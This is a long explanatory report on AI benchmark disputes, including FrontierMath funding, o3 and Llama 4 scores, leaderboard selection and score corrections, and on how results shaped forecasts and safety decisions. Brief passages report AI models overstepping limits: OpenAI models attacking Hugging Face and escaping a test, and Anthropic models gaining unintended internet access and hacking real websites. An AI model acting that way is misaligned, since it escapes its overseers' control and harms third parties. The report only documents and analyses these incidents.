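FrontierMath is a set of hundreds of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians and announced in November 2024. On 20 December OpenAI unveiled its o3 model and said it could solve over 25% of them, when no other model could solve more than 2%. The same day, Epoch AI updated its paper on the benchmark to thank OpenAI for its support. None of the four earlier versions had mentioned the company.

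A contractor for Epoch AI made the issue public in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Contributors had signed confidentiality agreements and avoided discussing the maths problems by email, but many did not know who was paying for the work or who could see it. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, replied in the comments that the organisation had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for openness. Fortune (2025) covered the dispute on 21 January, a month after the o3 announcement.

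Epoch AI then gave a fuller account in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 still in preparation, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, which it requested before the November launch and received shortly before the o3 announcement. But the contract did not prevent Epoch AI from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring their work, so Epoch AI was responsible for that part of the failure.

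The first correction, Besiroglu's reply, also needed correcting because it gave the impression that the set of 50 problems already existed. Epoch AI's lead mathematician wrote on Reddit that the team was still developing it. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer called the messages muddled and objected that OpenAI would own the problems in that set.

OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the problems. Several commenters on LessWrong thought the promise did not cover the main advantage of access, which is that a company can test many small experimental models on a hard benchmark and keep whichever changes raise the score, without training on the questions. Another commenter thought the benchmark did more good than harm because it informed the world about AI progress, but agreed that Epoch AI had been wrong to hide the arrangement. None of this shows that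 OpenAI inflated o3's score, but outsiders had less reason to trust the score than they had supposed.

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they start, and to disclose both publicly. Its results pages now include these disclosures. For example, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* mentions OpenAI's funding and exclusive access alongside the scores. It also says that xAI paid for a test of Grok 4, and that Epoch AI signed no confidentiality agreement and would have published the results whatever they were. Disclosing OpenAI's funding and access in the November 2024 paper would have prevented most of the dispute.

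### Two scores for o3

According to *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025), Epoch AI published its own test of the released o3 on 18 April 2025, nearly four months after OpenAI's announcement. The model solved about 10% of the problems.

OpenAI had qualified its original claim. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, had said that o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model used a great deal of computing power to answer. The higher figure attracted more attention, but the company had also published a lower score that matched Epoch AI's later finding, as BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* points out.

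Epoch AI suggested that the gap might be due to OpenAI using better tools around the model, more computing power, or different questions, since OpenAI had tested o3 on 180 problems and Epoch AI used 290. The different questions are unlikely to explain the whole gap. OpenAI's score of a quarter is equivalent to 45 problems solved, while Epoch AI's score of a tenth is equivalent to 29. If the larger set contained most of the smaller one, the released model solved fewer problems from a longer list.

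ARC Prize, which had tested o3 before its release, said the public version was a different model and that every released setting used less computing power than the version it had tested. An OpenAI employee, Wenda Zhou, explained that the company had made the public version faster and more useful for ordinary work.

OpenAI's statements were apparently accurate, so a rule against false statements would not have helped here. A developer that announces a score months before release should state the test conditions, repeat the test on the model customers receive, and publish both scores on release day.

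### Llama 4 and private testing

On LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, users enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, the model ranked second on the leaderboard with a rating of 1417.

Meta released a different version of Llama 4 Maverick from the one that ranked highly. Its announcement attributed the rating to "an experimental chat version", a phrase that was easy to overlook. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, Willison reported the ranking as the released model's and then added a correction. *Llama 4*, in the newsletter Interconnects, called Meta's failure to release the tested version a major slight to the company's community.

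In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena had responded by 8 April that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. According to The Decoder (2025), LMArena changed its policy and released more than 2,000 of the comparisons, which showed that the experimental model gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. By 11 April the released model was also on the leaderboard, and Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reported that a user on X had found it in 32nd place.

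In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the leaderboard did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the entry's name. But according to The Decoder, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

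Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, described a less visible kind of selection, in which a developer could see the scores of all its private variants on the leaderboard and publish only the best. They analysed about two million comparisons and found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before it launched Llama 4, and that Google had tested ten between January and March.

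This practice raises a score even when all the variants are equally good. Each measured rating combines a model's true rating with some luck, and the highest of many ratings has probably had good luck. For equally good variants with normally distributed errors:

expected best rating = true rating + m × standard error

Here m depends only on the number of variants. The standard error measures the typical size of the luck and shrinks as more people vote.

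| Private variants | m | Expected gain with a standard error of 5 points | Expected gain with a standard error of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 | 22 |

Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model on the real leaderboard. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two variants of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

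LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the error ranges of the identical copies overlapped, so the difference between their scores was ordinary noise. That is correct, but when a developer picks the best of several scores, that noise raises the score it reports.

LMArena had a better argument about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues reported inconsistent gains from their simulation, about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena pointed out that the result depended on how much variation Singh and colleagues had assumed. It calculated that a developer would gain about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that new votes would gradually remove the advantage. The 11-point gain agrees with the last row of the table for a standard error of 5 points.

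New votes remove only the luck from a variant's score, so a variant that voters really prefer keeps its lead. LMArena does not see this as a problem, because it thinks a benchmark should help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues worry that developers will learn to please the site's voters without making their models more useful elsewhere. The Llama 4 case fits this worry better than it fits the table, because Meta had tuned the experimental version for conversation. Singh and colleagues disclosed an interest of their own, since several of them worked for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard.

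"The Leaderboard Illusion" proposed that LMArena publish every score permanently and limit each developer to about three private variants at a time. LMArena instead planned that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. This rule would cover Meta, which tested 27 variants, but not Google, which tested ten. LMArena also stressed that it published only the score of the model a developer released. Simon Willison replied that people could use the unpublished scores to judge how well a company was doing at building useful models.

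A narrower rule, that leaderboards list only the exact versions the public can use, would have been enough for Llama 4. LMArena says it has always published results only for publicly available models, so it mainly needed to check that the tested version matched the released one.

### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI's Alexander Wei announced its result on X on 19 July, and Google followed two days later. According to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), only Google had officially entered and had its result certified by the Olympiad. OpenAI had asked three former medallists to grade its model's proofs.

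The companies gave different accounts of when they were supposed to announce their results. *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* reports that Harmonic, another AI company that took part, wrote on X that the Olympiad's board had asked participants to wait until 28 July. Willison quotes Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, as saying that his company had waited for independent experts to verify the results and for the students to receive their acclaim. Willison also quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown, who said that a board member had asked the company to wait until after the award ceremony, and that it had done so.

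These accounts could all be true, since the board may have asked more of the companies that entered than of one that didn't enter. But OpenAI's early post apparently put pressure on Google, which had planned its announcement for 28 July and released it a week earlier with the organisers' permission.

Nobody has shown that either score was wrong, but readers on 19 July had to rely on graders OpenAI had chosen. Certification was also limited, because the Olympiad could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing power they used, its president said, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*. A model may write many solutions and submit the best one, which a student working alone in an exam room cannot do.

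The organisers could have given the same date in writing to every developer likely to attempt the problems, including those that had not entered. They could not have enforced it against a company that had signed no agreement. But Brown said OpenAI had honoured the request it received, so a clearer request might have been enough.

### The Erdős problems that already had solutions

Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician, left hundreds of problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks them. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an executive at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others.

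Bloom replied that this misrepresented what had happened. His site listed a problem as open if he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed, but had not solved the problems itself. Weil deleted the post.

Finding those papers was useful, because a mathematician could otherwise have spent months on a question somebody had already answered. But it was evidence that GPT-5 could search the literature well, not that it could produce new proofs. OpenAI could have avoided the mistake by asking Bloom about the ten problems before posting.

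AI has since solved major open problems in mathematics, so the episode is a poor guide to what it can do now. On 1 September 2026 Epoch AI announced a benchmark of 68 significant Erdős problems that were open as of August, with Bloom as curator. Systems must prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. The problems are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check whether a proof is correct. The computer cannot confirm that a proof is new, so the benchmark still depends on an expert's knowledge of the literature.

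### Trading on unreleased results

People who see a result before it is published can profit from it. Anyone who read the Mythos draft before Fortune's report could have sold cybersecurity shares before their prices fell. Prediction markets offer a more direct way to profit, because people can bet on the result itself.

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a certain company's model leads a leaderboard at the end of the month, and the contract trades at 30 cents. The price implies roughly a 30% chance. An employee who has seen the new model's private score might put the chance at 90%, and could expect to make 60 cents on each contract. Buying the contracts would also raise the price, which could tip off rival companies. METR warns its staff about this kind of leak.

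Outside evaluators, early customers and leaderboard staff may see a score before the public does, so a ban on trading by the developer's employees would not cover many of the people with inside knowledge. A sudden price movement is weak evidence of wrongdoing, because traders may have noticed an impressive anonymous model on LMArena and guessed who made it.

### How to correct a result

A correction can mislead people if nobody announces it. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI published a blog post about GPT-6 Astra, withdrew it and put it back online with different scores. Forlini (2026) compared copies of the post in the Internet Archive and reported the changes in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*.

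| Score | First version | About three hours later | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |

Astra's score on the mathematics test stayed at 97.6%, so the changes briefly made its lead look larger. The private part of that test has only 41 problems, each worth about 2.4 percentage points, so Fable 5.1's fall from 87.8% to 78% represents four problems. Some other changes went against OpenAI's interest by raising two Anthropic models' scores on a health benchmark.

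OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, was not surprised by late changes but wanted developers who revise a score to state what had changed about the test. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, noted that the system card did not give the number of questions in the hallucination test. Without that number, readers cannot judge whether a change from 4.2% to 2% is noise.

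Epoch AI handled a much larger correction more openly. On 12 June 2026 it released a new version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, and links to the old version, which is marked as old. After a smaller correction in January, Epoch AI explained which scores it had regraded, which models it had retested and which of those had solved the corrected problems.

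The June correction still came about 19 months after the benchmark's launch. Few outsiders could have found the mistakes sooner because most of the questions were secret.

Anyone who discovers an error in a published result can follow a short procedure:

1. If checking will take more than a day, add a warning to the original post immediately.
2. Correct the original post. Put the old figure, the new figure, the date and the cause of the error at the top.
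3. Keep the old figure visible, so that people who have already quoted it can see what happened. If the post contains dangerous material, remove that material and say what kind it was.
4. Update any rankings, trend lines or forecasts that used the old figure, and say whether the conclusion has changed.
5. Notify the people who relied on the result, including journalists, forecasters and any company whose model it covered. Post the correction wherever the original appeared.
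6. Save the old version and its data, and credit the person who found the error.

For the invented Heron 3 test, a correction might read:

> We corrected this result on 12 May. We first reported that Heron 3 answered 142 of 200 questions correctly (71%). A reader found that our answer key was wrong for six questions. After regrading, the model's score falls to 138 (69%) and the biologists' average rises from 66% to 67%. We still cannot rule out that the model has this skill. Reviewers can still access the original answers and grades.

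## What developers, safety researchers and governments do with results

An evaluation result has practical value only if it changes somebody's decision. It is hard to prove that a result did so, because companies seldom give all their reasons and often face several pressures to make the same decision. The evidence is best when the decision is dated after the result was published, a statement names the result as the reason, and no other explanation is equally good. Few cases from 2025 and 2026 meet all three conditions.

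### OpenAI's "code red"

Google released Gemini 3 in mid-November 2025, with strong scores in mathematics, coding and reasoning about images and text. On 1 December OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, reports that he wanted more resources for ChatGPT and would delay other projects, including advertising. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), he would also delay work on autonomous agents. Altman told staff that a reasoning model due the following week had beaten Gemini 3 in OpenAI's internal evaluations.

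OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1. On GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional work, GPT-5.2 matched or beat human experts 70.9% of the time, compared with 53.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to unnamed insiders cited by DW, OpenAI meant the launch to counter Google's advances. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". Kahn (2025) reports in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that some customers had been testing the model for several weeks, so OpenAI must have largely finished it before the memo, and perhaps before Gemini 3 came out. Google's scores could have affected the release date, but they are very unlikely to be why OpenAI built the model.

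The shift of staff and computing power to ChatGPT is better documented, because Simo confirmed it. But benchmarks were only one of the pressures on OpenAI. Gemini had reached 650 million monthly users in October, OpenAI hoped to raise another $100 billion, and dozens of its top researchers had left for competitors. OpenAI had declared code reds before, which its chief research officer, Mark Chen, described in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) as a way to focus staff on one topic. Google had declared its own three years earlier, when ChatGPT's popularity seemed to threaten its search business.

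This case is weak evidence against publishing evaluations. Gemini 3 was already on sale, so OpenAI could have tested it even if Google had published no scores.

### After Anthropic restricted Mythos

The release of Claude Mythos Preview is a better test of how rivals react to a published result, because most of them could not try the model. Anthropic limited access to it when it published benchmark summaries in April 2026.

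In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said the rating required stronger safeguards.

This caution resembles Anthropic's, but OpenAI based its explanation on its own tests. OpenAI's policy had also required extra safeguards at the Critical level since April 2025, a year before the Mythos announcement. OpenAI might have acted the same way even if Anthropic had published nothing.

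Anthropic has since kept another model for internal use only. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes this "Model 2", which appears in the company's August 2026 risk report. It scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. On Anthropic's general capability index it was only 1.5 points ahead, about a month of progress. Mowshowitz guesses that the company may have withheld Model 2 because it was too specialised, too dangerous or likely to speed up rivals. If the last guess is right, Anthropic protected itself only partly, since rivals could learn from the risk report that such a model existed.

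### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Some safety frameworks take a rival's conduct into account. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It would first "rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed", publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the other developer's.

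OpenAI's announcement about Astra still linked to this version in September 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company is revising the framework, so the wording may change.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. A reasonable argument for it is that if an equally dangerous model is available with weak safeguards, attackers will use that one, and OpenAI's stricter rules will mainly inconvenience its own customers. But the least careful developer could then set the standard for everyone. If three companies block 95%, 90% and 60% of dangerous requests, the first two could both drop to 61% and still be more protective than the third.

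OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent this if the third company's model is much less capable. To apply it, OpenAI must know what the rival's model can do and how easily people can bypass its safeguards. An exaggerated benchmark score could therefore help justify weaker safeguards at another company. The promise to acknowledge any adjustment publicly at least gives outsiders a chance to challenge the evidence.

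Stelling and colleagues found that several of the twelve companies they studied measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the group. Anthropic's August report covers both the total risk from its models and their marginal risk, which is the risk they add given that other developers' models exist. Marginal risk helps in judging whether holding back one model would make a difference. But ten developers could each truthfully report a small marginal risk even if the total risk from their models were large.

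Legal duties may limit how far a company can relax its safety requirements. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with Californian and European law. Its rule for accepting risk depends on the scale and probability of harm and on the safeguards in place, and makes no exception for what rivals do. The framework applies alongside the Preparedness Framework, so relaxing a requirement in one would not remove the commitments in the other.

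Companies can also rewrite their thresholds. Mowshowitz expects a leading developer to change or ignore a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He also expects developers to act on an obvious danger that their thresholds miss, and thinks OpenAI and Anthropic have so far made good decisions about what to release. On this view, the effect of a result depends mainly on the company's judgement, which outsiders cannot predict from the written threshold.

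### How METR's assessment changed forecasts

Forecasters gave the clearest response to a published result, because they date their predictions and explain their revisions. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project compared events with its scenario *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%.

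METR's time horizons had already contributed to one revision. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cited METR's updated measurements and the scores of new models. Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder", the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work, from late 2029 to mid-2028. He now thought that time horizons were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him enough to cut the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

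The forecasts got only slightly shorter in August. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) favoured a different method, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. They had come to see serious weaknesses in time horizons, partly because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to full automation of coding.

METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November, and the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts five days later. The forecasters' main milestone was now a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given a 50% chance that AI would reach this milestone before 2029. In November all the forecasters thought this would probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately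 slowed down substantially. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues said METR's report was the biggest single reason their forecasts changed. Because they made forecasts both before and after the report, their statement is strong evidence that it changed their minds.

They calculated that AI itself was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. METR had estimated a total speed-up of about two and guessed that AI accounted for 80% of it. One way to combine these figures is to assign AI 80% of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale:

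speed-up due to AI = (total speed-up)^0.8

The answer depends heavily on which METR estimate the formula uses. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the alternatives in the table.

| METR's estimate | Total speed-up | Speed-up due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest alternative analysis | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 1.7 |
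| Highest alternative analysis | 2.9 | 2.3 |

Even the most aggressive of the August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If Greenblatt meant the effect of AI on overall progress, the figure in the second row of the table is at the top of his range and the figure in the third row is far outside it. METR favoured a figure near two partly because of evidence that Anthropic redacted, so the forecasters were relying on METR's judgement as well as its data.

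They then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways.

| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste, its judgement about which ideas to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Extend company staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how far Anthropic has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
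| Extend the growth in AI's speed-up of research per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Use the full forecasting model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Several of the methods depend on Anthropic's data or on METR's interpretation of it, so an error in either could shift more than one date. This makes the general agreement less reassuring than it looks. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible modelling mistakes, though they doubted that any would undermine the main conclusions. They could not determine why their earlier model had been wrong.

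### Whether insiders had already said as much

Mowshowitz was surprised that so many people found the report surprising. He changed his own views only slightly, because people inside the companies "were already shouting from the rooftops" that their private information pointed to short timelines.

The public record partly supports him. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The system card for one of its Haiku models gave an estimate of about 1.7. Anthropic had also reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It cautioned that this figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain, because it counted lines of code and ignored their quality.

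But in August Anthropic had told the public that the speed-up was "not yet" twofold, while admitting in private that it might be. Readers also had reason to discount a company's claims about its own progress, especially when it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and they could not easily check those claims. Mowshowitz notes that public models' scores alone are consistent with steady progress apart from a single jump at Mythos. The acceleration becomes clear only when internal models' scores are included.

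METR's main contribution may therefore have been credibility. The AI Futures Project published a new forecast after METR's report but not after the Opus 5.5 system card, even though the card's estimate of "at least 1.5" is compatible with METR's 1.9. This is only weak evidence, because the forecasters may have been waiting for their next regular update.

### Whether Anthropic crossed its own threshold

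Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety framework, includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, meeting the threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate reached before AI contributed much to research. The automation of research, rather than growth in computing power or other inputs, must also be a plausible cause.

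Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's public report alone that the company appeared to have crossed it already. METR had called it plausible that even Anthropic's July models had crossed its early warning threshold.

METR's published measurement cannot settle the question, because its estimate of 1.9 is just below the required doubling and the confidence interval includes values well below and well above two. The second condition has better support, since METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Anthropic could also meet the threshold through a forecast that outsiders never see, because the wording includes "or expect".

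Cotra argued that doubling overall progress requires a much larger increase in the speed of research work. Capabilities grow through both computing power and better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. She widened this to 2 to 3 times because the size and causes of the speed-up are uncertain. She then assumed that researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter about equally. With unchanged computing power for experiments, this gives:

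speed-up in labour = (speed-up in methods)²

Researchers would therefore need to work about 4 to 9 times as fast. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raised her estimate to roughly 10 times. Anthropic's staff had informally estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times.

The calculation is sensitive to its starting point. If overall progress were only 1.4 times as fast, methods would need to improve about 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, and the labour speed-up would be about 3 before any adjustment for harder ideas. The match with the staff's figure is also weak confirmation. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk and noted that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

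METR had also complained in that review, published in May, that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it. Anthropic's July policy defined its threshold by the speed of progress, and its August report estimated that speed. Anthropic may have been responding to METR, but it could also have already planned the changes, or made them because its own models were improving.

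### Slowdowns at OpenAI and Anthropic

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* to explain changes to its pace of development. It cited its models' attack on Hugging Face and preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* that OpenAI paused certain frontier training. Constantin puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%.

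Here a developer did give a capability result as a reason for its actions. The result also had a defined consequence, because OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development as well as at release once a model reaches the Critical level. However, the attack alone might have led to many of the same measures, since monitoring and a secure research environment are natural responses to models that have escaped from a test.

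The evidence about Astra was also OpenAI's own, so the case shows the value of testing more than of sharing results. Two weeks later OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and described its safeguards for release, and by 3 September it was publishing Astra's benchmark scores. It has since said that pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post. OpenAI proposed common thresholds so that a developer that holds back does not lose ground to others.

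Anthropic also reported slowing its reinforcement learning to improve safety. Cotra connects both companies' decisions to a series of incidents in which models had acted against their developers' intentions.

Anthropic's response to the events at OpenAI is the best example of a developer learning from a rival. Mowshowitz writes that those events prompted Anthropic to review its past tests on a large scale. It found that models in one evaluation had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. The information from OpenAI was probably more useful to Anthropic than a benchmark score would have been, because it concerned an accident and Anthropic could search its own records for the same kind of failure.

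More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026 that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Cotra attributes the growing support for a slowdown to both the incidents and an apparent acceleration in progress. The letter came out three months before METR's assessment, so the assessment cannot have prompted it. Many signatories could have seen signs of acceleration at their companies, which fits Mowshowitz's claim that insiders had already raised the alarm.

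### What governments do with results

A result is most likely to have a traceable effect on policy when a law or a company's legal commitments refer to it. OpenAI wrote a framework to comply with California's law and the European Code of Practice. In it, the company commits to testing models before deployment against levels set in advance, and to not deploying a model without further safeguards if the remaining risk is too high. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. A regulator can compare such commitments with the company's conduct, even if no official reacted to the original score.

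New laws and declarations are harder to attribute to a particular result. When California's legislators passed SB 53, they cited inconsistent reporting by developers, which was a complaint about missing information. Governments and companies signed the Paris Call four days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, but they had presumably negotiated most of the text before then. Even if METR's time-horizon graph helped inspire Senator Bernie Sanders's calls for a slowdown, he had other reasons for concern, including the opinions of prominent scientists.

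In response to the November assessment, the journalist Kelsey Piper proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agreed that legislators should want to see the full report and whatever else the company knew. A subpoena could give elected officials the redacted evidence without giving it to rival developers. But Congress would need experts to interpret the material, and a leak could cause the harm that Anthropic said it wanted to avoid. Piper and Mowshowitz are commentators, so their proposal shows that the report influenced public debate, which is a smaller effect than changing policy.

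Lorica thinks METR's finding makes it more urgent to decide what counts as AI-driven self-improvement when regulating developers. The assessment also shows how hard such a rule would be to write. Suppose a law required a pause once AI progress doubled in speed. METR's alternative analyses differed so much that a company and a regulator could use the same data and disagree about whether the law applied. Legislators would have to specify the benchmark, the baseline period and the method of calculation, and developers would have a reason to influence all three.

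### How to respond to a new result

The original report is the best place to start. Several outlets described METR's assessment within a day, but they were all describing the same measurement. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), for example, summarised it as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's own conclusion applied only to well-specified tasks and had a wide range of uncertainty.

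The next thing to check is which model the evaluators tested, when they tested it and whether anyone has corrected the report since. A claim about Anthropic's research in October 2026 does not automatically apply to its models from July or to another company.

The size of the uncertainty determines how far a reader should change their mind. Suppose a reader believed before November that Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.3, and was 90% sure that the true figure was between 1.0 and 1.7. A standard way to combine this belief with a new estimate is to average their logarithms, giving more weight to the more precise one:

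new belief = (w₁ × old belief + w₂ × new estimate) / (w₁ + w₂)

Each weight, w, is 1 divided by the square of the standard error. If the reader takes METR's estimate of 1.9 and assumes its interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers all the uncertainty, the new belief is about 1.6. But that interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. If the reader treats METR's looser range of 1.3 to 3 as an 80% range around an estimate of 2, the new belief is only about 1.4.

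Redactions can be another reason to give an evaluation's results less weight. When METR lists evidence as redacted, readers cannot check that evidence and have to decide how much they trust METR's judgement. The results deserve even less weight if the evaluator was not allowed to say that material had been redacted, or if the developer could edit the conclusions.

A second measurement is most useful if it uses different data and a different method. OpenAI's record of pretraining loss did, but it concerned another company, and two broader measures of capability did not show the same break in trend. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes new work by METR and three other organisations, but the work will cover alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so it may not measure the speed of research.

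How long to wait for confirmation of a result depends on the decision. A software maintainer who hears that a new model can find serious flaws should start looking for flaws in their own software immediately, because the work is useful even if the result proves exaggerated. An investor financing a data centre has more reason to wait, since the money is hard to recover. Legislators may have to vote before a second measurement exists, but they could pass a temporary rule that they must review against newer evidence on a set date.
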